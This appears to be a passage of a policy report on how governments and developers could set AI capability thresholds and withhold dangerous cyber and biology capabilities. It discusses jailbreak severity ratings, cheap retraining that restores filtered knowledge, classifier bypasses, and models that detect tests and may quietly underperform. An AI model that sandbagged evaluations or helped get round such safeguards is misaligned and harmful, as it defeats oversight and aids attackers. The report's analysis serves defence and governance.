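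The Forum suggests using compute to pick out models for closer examination, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. Officials can use compute to decide which developers to question, but it is too crude a measure for deciding which models to restrict.

### Scores on capability tests

A capability threshold restricts a model once it can perform a stated task at a stated level. The Forum collected the cybersecurity thresholds that six large developers had in force in January 2026. Five based their thresholds on capabilities, while Meta based its on outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a company that follows good security practice. Most of the thresholds concerned whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack alone.

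One of these thresholds has already affected what customers can buy. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that, with tools but no human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI set this threshold and ran the tests itself. When it decided that its Astra model had reached that level, it planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

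A government would have to define its threshold more exactly than developers do. Developers use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum concedes that each company decides for itself what they mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the developers' published policies and gave each less than 25% for defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could check. In biology, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* objected in April 2025 that the US government had not even said which types of risk were most important to test for.

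An enforceable version would name the test, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Even then, a model near the pass mark could pass or fail by chance. If the test has 100 questions and the pass mark is 60, a model that would get 58% right on a very long test will still pass on more than a third of its attempts.

The available tests also measure different things. Hacking puzzles are cheap and quick to mark, but a model may have seen published solutions during training. Simulated networks are more realistic, although they usually have no defenders. Question sets make models easy to compare until all the good ones score near the top, as has happened with the virology test. The Forum therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence. That is sound advice for a company's safety team, but it is harder to use in export law, where a seller needs to know whether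 it must apply for a licence.

### What a test can miss

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, hacking tools, extra training or more attempts. The Forum notes that developers have no standard way of doing this, so their scores are hard to compare. A legal threshold would make the problem worse by reversing the usual incentive. Developers normally want high scores, but a developer whose sales depend on staying below the threshold would profit from a low one. It could get a low score without cheating, by ending elicitation early.

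A model's abilities can also grow after testing, when customers connect it to new tools or retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around the safeguards, and that retraining can weaken the safeguards further. It proposes specifying in advance which changes require a new test. This could work for hosted access, where the developer can see which tools the model has. With open weights, outsiders can change the model without telling anyone, so testers have to try the likely modifications before release.

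The same framework warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves more cautiously when tested, its score will understate its capabilities. Testers can use a version trained not to refuse, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but this only deals with open refusals. A model that quietly underperformed would be much harder to catch.

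Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, and questions about biology or cryptography may themselves be sensitive. The United States has gone further and classified the threshold it uses for frontier models. But a developer commits money and months of work to a model before anyone can test it. If it doesn't know the threshold, it can't design safeguards to suit, dispute a mistaken score, or predict whether it will be allowed to sell the model.

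Examination boards have long published the syllabus, the pass mark and some practice papers, keeping only the real questions secret. A government could do the same with its threshold tests and let developers submit unfinished models for an early assessment. For the most sensitive subjects, even the syllabus might reveal too much, but that would justify classifying only those parts, not the whole threshold.

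### Measured uplift

Capability tests measure the model. Uplift measures the difference it makes to a person:

**uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best free alternative)**

P stands for probability, and the free alternative is whatever an attacker can get without passing a check, such as a search engine, a textbook or an open-weight model. Suppose that 2% of attackers would succeed at some harmful task with the best free alternative and 6% would succeed with a new model, so the uplift is four percentage points. A year later, somebody publishes a free model with which 5% would succeed. The first model's uplift falls to one point, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

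The absolute increase in risk is a better guide than the relative increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. In the earlier example, a perfectly effective restriction would prevent four successes per hundred attempts at first, and one after the free model is released.

Uplift comes closest of the five measures to what a restriction is meant to prevent, but researchers can rarely measure it well. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%, and more than 8,000 in each group for a rise from 5% to 6%. Active Site's laboratory trial, which was large for this field, had 153 participants in total. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they test them on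 harmless substitutes and estimate the uplift for a real one from the results.

Some researchers instead build the estimate from parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks such as ransomware against small companies into steps, then estimates the risk first with no significant use of AI and again with AI fully in use. The method needs no volunteers and shows which step affects the result most. But many of its inputs are also estimates, and its published scenarios concern crimes for money, which are far more common than attempts at mass murder and leave far more data.

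With evidence this thin, the burden of proof can matter more than the number chosen as the threshold. Anthropic acted once it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold. If it had waited for proof, the same small trial would have justified doing nothing. A law based on uplift would have to specify which of these standards applies.

### A scale that moves with other tools

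Anthropic included a version of uplift in a draft severity scale that it published in July 2026, when it put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide. The scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic wants developers and governments to use the same terms when they discuss how dangerous a jailbreak is.

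Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores. Three of the axes are the number of different attacks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The fourth, "capability gain", is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score on this axis if the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. It scores lower if the model gives a mix of good and bad answers that only an expert could sort. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

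Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging component that very many programs contain. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, and no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two other examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a harmless exercise from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

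The low rating for Log4Shell makes sense because defenders caught up too. There is a repair, and a scanner that shows the flaw to an attacker also shows it to the owner of the system. A free model that gives biological advice does not come with a vaccine. Uplift can therefore shrink for two very different reasons, which the subtraction hides:

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Success with the model | Success with the best free alternative | Uplift |
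|---|---|---|---|
| The model launches | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| A free model nearly matches it | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Defenders fix the weakness | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

The uplift figure can fall because defenders fix the weakness, which leaves the public safer than before the model launched. It can also fall because a free model nearly matches the restricted one, in which case an attacker's chances have more than doubled, from 2% to 5%. Anyone using a scale of this kind should check both columns before concluding that the risk has fallen.

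### Does a moving line protect anyone?

A relative threshold restricts a model only if it adds enough danger to what is already available. An absolute threshold restricts any model that passes a fixed level of danger, regardless of what else is available. Developers have been moving towards relative thresholds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies allowed for comparisons with rival models. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's policy required it to announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival.

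A reasonable argument for this is that restricting one seller burdens hospitals and researchers but stops few attackers if they can get the same help elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise treats the added risk of an open release as minimal if the release only provides what is already cheap and accessible.

But Williams and colleagues note that the argument applies to misuse only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. An attacker who has heard only of the famous model, and would otherwise have had a 2% chance, gains four percentage points when its seller drops the safeguards. The one-point figure applies only to attackers who would have found the free model. A seller also needs to know how capable the rival model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies have trouble establishing either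 for their own products.

Relative lines can also drift upward. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by up to one percentage point, and each new model becomes freely available before the next one arrives. Ten releases can then raise that chance from 2% to 12% without breaking the rule. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that a developer can get any increase approved by taking smaller steps, without slowing its overall pace. With ten developers each adding a little, the total rises ten times as fast. Williams and colleagues add that the least careful developer ends up setting the standard, whereas no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

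The drift stops if the baseline stays fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Measured against the original 2%, the free model in the example has an uplift of three points, so its release would have needed a decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially firm about open weights, and says developers should not justify releasing them by comparison with their own previous open release.

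A baseline should also count only what an attacker can get without being checked. If it included restricted models, the publisher of the free 5% model could point to the restricted 6% model and claim to be adding nothing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar problem: developers count the models they expect rivals to release, and each behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will.

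An absolute line avoids these problems, but it doesn't account for models that are already free. Once the free 5% model is out, a rule against selling anything above 4% prevents customers from buying the restricted model, while attackers can still use the free one. The level is also hard to measure because mass-casualty attacks are too rare to provide good statistics.

A threshold that moves with the market protects people only while the restricted model is ahead of freely available ones. After that, it only spares honest customers a restriction that no longer achieves much. Preventing the capability from spreading requires a fixed threshold that applies before anyone publishes the weights, and it has to bind the publisher of the free model as well as the company selling the stronger one. A government could sensibly use both, with a fixed threshold for open release and a relative one for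 deciding when to lift limits on hosted access. If it uses only the relative threshold, it will approve each step and may never decide how much total risk it accepts.

### Residual risk after safeguards

The thresholds described so far can all be based on what a model could do without safeguards. A residual-risk threshold is based on the danger that remains when the safeguards are working. Safety engineers usually take this approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and that engineers reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

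In the running example, suppose safeguards stop nine attackers out of ten from getting useful help. Those nine fall back on the free alternative and each have a 2% chance of succeeding, while the tenth has a 6% chance. The average is 2.4%, so the residual uplift is 0.4 percentage points instead of 4. A developer could sell this model under a two-point limit that it would fail without safeguards. Such a limit gives developers a reason to build good safeguards and lets legitimate users have the product.

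However, if somebody publishes a bypass that works for everyone, the uplift could return from 0.4 points to four within hours, and a licence based on the lower estimate would be out of date. The average may also mislead, because the tenth of attackers who get past the safeguards are likely to be more skilled and persistent than the rest, and so more likely to succeed with the help they get.

Developers can hire people to attack the safeguards before launch, but this tests only the attacks those people think of. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. A regulator should therefore ask for two estimates, one with safeguards and one without, to see how much depends on the safeguards working. For an open-weight model the two are nearly the same, because anyone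 who has the file can remove the safeguards.

### Prohibited functions, and a test case

A list of prohibited functions names tasks that the model may not perform for ordinary customers. Export officials are used to lists, customers can read them, and writing one doesn't require estimating probabilities. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 sorts cyber requests into four groups. The prohibited group includes ransomware and sabotage of power, water or medical devices. The "high-risk dual use" group includes writing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in, both of which are routine work for security professionals. Anthropic blocks these too, until it can better limit them to people it trusts. The other two groups are "low-risk dual use" and benign requests.

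Even this list contains a relative threshold. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to allow the discovery of the rest. Someone still has to measure what those models can do, and a blocked request may become allowed when a rival model improves.

The harder problem for a list is a danger its writers didn't foresee. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, during tests of unreleased models, each company's researchers had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

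*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing week that ended with the announcement. On the Monday, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards, which the companies say is unrelated to the discovery announced later that week. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has said which current standards the later discovery affects, or whether it weakens or completely breaks them. Its mass-casualty potential is therefore unknown. Cryptography protects remote commands and software updates for vital infrastructure, so a practical break could be very serious,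 but a small theoretical weakness would harm nobody.

A list written a year earlier probably would not have covered this. The Forum's collection from January 2026 dates from about that time, and none of the six developers' cyber thresholds in it mentions cryptography. They refer to unknown software flaws, malware, network intrusions and, in Meta's case, fraud. The Forum's report mentions cryptography only as one of the skills that some hacking puzzles test.

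Amazon's threshold requires help with automating the exploitation of "new, high-value vulnerabilities", so the discovery alone would not meet it, even if a generous reader counted the weakness as such a vulnerability. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds likewise require working attacks. A weakness in the mathematics may take years to lead to a working attack, or may never do so.

Anthropic's July list also had no entry for attacks on the mathematics underlying cryptography. Its nearest entry was research testing of cryptographic protocols, which Anthropic classed as low-risk dual use. This suggests that cryptography was not a leading worry, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had considered mathematical attacks and dismissed the danger. Later that month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview.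 One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, but they gave anyone maintaining a list good reason to add an entry more than four months before the December announcement.

Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, in effect extending the list after the discovery. Listing such attacks earlier would not have prevented the discovery, because the developers' own researchers were using the models and a limit on sales only affects customers. The new safeguards will also cover internal models.

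A complete ban on such work would also have drawbacks. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and the companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to replace them. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is standard in the field. A restriction on American developers would also not bind researchers elsewhere.

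A list works well for dangers that people already understand, such as ransomware. For other dangers, a broader duty to report any unexpected ability to attack widely used systems would have been more likely to cover the December findings, though developers would have to judge what counts as unexpected. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the government, then consulted it about what to disclose and when.

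## Can one dangerous capability be withheld while the rest of the model is sold?

Once a developer has listed the functions it wants to withhold, it needs to remove or block them without degrading the rest of the product. Before training, it can leave hazardous text out of the data. After training, it can try to erase the hazardous knowledge or teach the model to refuse certain requests. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can also screen requests and answers with a separate AI system, called a safety classifier, and send anything it flags to a weaker model.

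Filtering and erasure are meant to remove the capability. Refusals and classifiers leave it in the weights but make it harder to reach, so their effectiveness depends much more on who holds the weights.

### Leaving the data out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to test whether a model that never reads about a subject stays ignorant of it. A program first searched every document for biology terms linked to weapons. Nearly 92% of the documents went straight into the training set. The strictest filter discarded all the rest, including harmless biology, while a less strict version used a small AI classifier to keep some of them for the last stage of training. Even with the classifier, screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

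The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

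That is a large improvement on a weak baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing. The project that supplied their text spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and the text was only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Their point is reasonable for novices. A team that can assemble an expert library on biological weapons is less likely to be stopped, though it also has less need of the model's knowledge.

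Removing individual words and word fragments from training data works better than removing whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After word-level filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, it matched one trained with about one-thirtieth. The word-level models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

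Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than commercial models. Filtering out medicine also has a drawback, because a model with no medical knowledge can't help doctors with medical questions.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers have already used data filtering in a released biological design tool. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned from about 9 trillion units of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It can predict the effects of genetic changes and propose new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* gives ethics and safety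 as the reason.

At first the exclusion seemed to work well. In the developers' tests, Evo 2 did no better than chance at completing proteins from human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* cites the weaker performance on human viruses as evidence that the choice of training data affects what a model can do.

Outside researchers then tested how long the gap would last once anyone could retrain the model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training partly restored the model's ability to make predictions about viruses. On one task the retrained model scored 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports that some excluded knowledge came back after less than an hour of computing on a single chip. It also reports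 that the original model contained useful signals about viruses that its ordinary output did not reveal.

Neither result means that Evo 2 is now a practical weapons tool. Wei and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. The tests also did not include an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much capability the exclusion had removed.

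Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from AISI, filled this gap in October 2026. They trained matching pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering did well at removing one subject while sparing related ones, although most of the loss was in a single family of viruses.

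Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, but most relevant protein data is already public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sensitive data. Controlling the data could work reasonably well, because their models learned little about a virus family unless they had trained on it.

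### Erasing knowledge and teaching refusal

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. Typically, the developer trains the model further so that hazardous questions produce scrambled internal activity or meaningless answers, while the model can still answer ordinary questions.

Unlearned models can appear safe, but modifying them can undo the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues note that others have consistently reversed unlearning methods within several hundred steps of retraining. In their own tests, one leading method quickly stopped working even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology, so a customer adapting the model to office work could remove the safeguard by accident. Their models trained on filtered data did not regain the dangerous knowledge under the same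 retraining. Rathi and Radford likewise found filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Unlearning probably changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, has the same weakness. It is cheap and stops many casual requests, but a jailbreak or a little retraining can bring the answers back. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, models with word-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the common worry that filtering undermines refusals because a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and decline questions about it.

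Unlearning has one advantage over filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a hazardous question, a filtered model could answer correctly, but models with the unlearning safeguard mostly could not. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

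### A capability that can be switched off

Data filtering withholds the same knowledge from every customer. A vaccine laboratory that needs the excluded virology must have a second model, and training a separate version for each kind of customer would be extremely expensive at the size of today's leading models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting all the versions from one training run by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the shared part of the network, so much of what the model learns about virology collects in that module. The seller can leave the module on for an approved laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

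The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run produced five versions that behaved much like five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. A related method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also confines a subject to removable weights. It gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the subject and keeping other knowledge, but used more computing.

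Modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because nobody can correctly label everything in a huge training set. Roland and colleagues tested both methods with half the labels missing. On the removed subject, their modular model performed as well as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Even the modular method therefore left a good deal of the subject behind.

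The evidence on tampering is also weaker than it looks. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed subjects with about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability. They have not tested the method on a frontier model, or after the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. For now, a commercial developer that wants to sell two versions of its best model has to separate them with software around the model.

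### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling a model while restricting access to some of its dangerous capabilities. It launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable went on general sale with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Mythos had some of those classifiers lifted and was available only to a small group of approved organisations.

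The classifiers check both the customer's request and Fable's answer. If they flag either, Fable stops and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The customer gets a notice when this happens. Anthropic also keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests that each seem harmless.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, has two advantages over refusing them. A customer whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets a competent answer. An attacker whose request is flagged gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway, so the classifier only has to protect the capabilities that the stronger model adds. Opus 4.8 could still help the attacker if it is itself dangerous, so it needs its own safeguards.

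The separation held up well in tests before launch. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's set of offensive cyber tasks, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the harmful single requests. Outsiders working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and found none.

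However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, which is realistic for a company that can monitor its own servers.

Fable kept most of its value with the dangerous capability withheld. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, and it still scored four points above the next-best model, which was Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions. Both figures are averages over many kinds of work, and a biologist would have a very different experience.

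### Four kinds of request and a safety margin

The classifiers are supposed to tell apart the four categories of cyber request that Anthropic published in July. The boundaries depend on how much each task helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, hiding an intrusion, sabotaging a power or water system | Block all of it |
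| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, assessing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit it to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing repairs, reading logs, studying captured malware | Allow it, apart from mistaken blocks |

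High-risk dual-use requests are difficult to restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that a break-in test differs from a break-in in who does the work and who authorised it. A classifier is given the text of the request, and an attacker can write the same words as a hospital's security contractor. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because it would still lack the necessary information about the customer.

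Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, so Anthropic allows only requests that look very clearly safe and deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin". A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will usually unlock only something in this margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch.

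Because attackers are rare, widening the margin blocks many honest requests for each additional malicious one it stops. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million cyber requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks about 10,000 honest requests. If the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99 malicious requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it stops nine more malicious requests and blocks about 40,000 more honest ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine could have helped shut down a region's power supply, but not if they would only have helped deface websites.

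Fable's margin grew again after a reported bypass led to a government restriction in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, including some from defenders repairing software that attackers want to exploit.

Biologists lost more access, because at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might use its models for highly risky biological research. It admitted the new safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

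Anthropic's own results give some idea of what researchers lose when a capability is withheld. Its protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. A university chemist who bought Fable paid the same price per token but got the older model for that kind of work. Anthropic planned to give a few researchers access to a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but this does little for a student, a new company or a laboratory in a country with few approved institutions.

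Developers can narrow this margin. Fable 5.1, for instance, lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code. Developers can adjust a classifier in days, but they would have to retrain a filtered model to restore what they had left out.

### Why the protection weakens on download

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the seller's classifiers. The other methods change the weights, so some of their effect remains after the weights are published, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for as long as they like.

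| Method | How an approved expert could get the capability | What remains after anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer trains a second model | A gap in knowledge, until somebody retrains the model |
| Removable modules | The seller switches the module on | A similar gap, if the developer deletes the module before release |
| Unlearning | The seller supplies the original model | A thin barrier that retraining usually breaks |
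| Refusal training | The seller supplies a version that refuses less | A thin barrier that retraining usually breaks |
| Classifiers and routing | The seller turns them off for one account | Nothing that the user cannot leave out |

Hosting also makes a failure easier to correct. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the seller can retrain the classifier, search its logs and close accounts. The seller of an open-weight model can release a repaired version if somebody works out how to restore a missing capability, but every existing copy remains vulnerable, and the repair reaches only the people who choose to download it.

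This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. A thief who stole the weights that Fable and Mythos share would have the full model without its classifiers. If Anthropic had filtered the training data instead, the stolen model would at least have a gap in its knowledge. Filtering can therefore benefit a hosted model too.

### Can general skill fill the gap?

Even a perfect filter removes only what the developer thought to remove, and a capable model may recover the missing information. The simplest way is for someone to supply it, as experiments with filtered models have done. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to search for, a person could have found it without the model, so the model may add little. That is partly right, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models did far better than novices with only the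 internet. A model without any knowledge of virology could still be a useful assistant if it can interpret scientific papers well.

Leaving one group of viruses out of a model's training data does not remove its general ability to design a viral genome. Evo 2's training data still included bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Scientific American reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design new bacteriophages, which may lead to treatments for bacterial infections.

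Filtering becomes even less effective as general models merge with design tools. Anthropic never specifically trained Mythos 5 to predict whether a virus's shell would assemble, but Mythos-class models outperformed dedicated protein models at the task. If that holds for more dangerous properties, filtering the data of specialised tools will offer less protection each year unless developers of general models also restrict their models' biology capabilities.

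Cyber capabilities are probably the hardest to separate, because a programmer repairing a flaw and an intruder looking for one both need to read code closely and notice where it goes wrong. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity from a model, but their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted similar text. This is little evidence of whether a model that has read millions of ordinary programs could still find a flaw. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap heavily.

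O'Brien and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that fits these results: filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. By that rule, filtering suits specialised virology much better than hacking, for which developers will have to rely on classifiers and checks on customers.

A model's general programming skill can also help people undo a filter. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and that general AI models can help remove safeguards from open biological models. The $80 estimate was for someone who knew how to retrain a model. Until recently most people lacked that skill, but coding agents are steadily reducing the need for it.

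### The case for removing only part of a capability

Filtering takes few resources compared with training, and in these experiments it did little or no measurable harm to unrelated skills, so it can be worthwhile even if it does not stop every attacker. Someone who downloads a filtered model but cannot retrain it gets worse answers to dangerous questions, even if they know one or two jailbreaks. Honest users can also adapt the model without accidentally restoring the dangerous capability.

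Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a strong one. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attackers and fail independently, fewer than 1% of attackers get past all three. In practice the failures will be related, because an attacker who can defeat one safeguard can often defeat the next. Layers therefore help most against the many unskilled attackers and least against a state laboratory.

The main objection is that partial removal can create false confidence. A developer might publish the weights of a dangerous model because it had filtered the training data, even though the evidence so far suggests that restoring the missing capability may cost less than $100 in computing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the research behind Wei and colleagues' account, warns against treating filtering as sufficient on its own. This is a good reason to test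 an open model after a serious attempt to restore the missing capability and to base the release decision on the result, but not a reason to leave the hazardous data in.

For hosted models, partial removal could also reduce over-blocking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could sell a filtered model to everyone and give trusted customers access to a separate library of dual-use knowledge, which the model would consult when answering them. The model's ability to use information it was never trained on is a weakness in an open release, but it would be useful here. A vaccine laboratory could be given access to the library, for example, provided that the seller could reliably distinguish it from customers who should not have access.

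## Who may buy, and how can a seller check?

A seller that gives vaccine laboratories more access than it gives the public has to verify that a customer is a vaccine laboratory and detect whether someone else later uses the account. OpenAI launched a scheme of this kind for security professionals in February 2026, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Anthropic now runs one with mostly the same steps.

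### From application to suspension

| Step | What the seller does | What only a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects the customer's name, employer and account details | Nothing |
| Identity and affiliation | Compares a photo ID with a live selfie, and a company with its public registration | Confirmation that a passport is genuine |
| Stated purpose | Asks for evidence, such as a test report or a client's reference | Criminal records, and intelligence about front companies |
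| Tiered permissions | Loosens some safeguards for named staff | Nothing, unless the law limits who may have them |
| Logging | Keeps requests and answers, and searches them for misuse | Warnings about what a known group is attempting |
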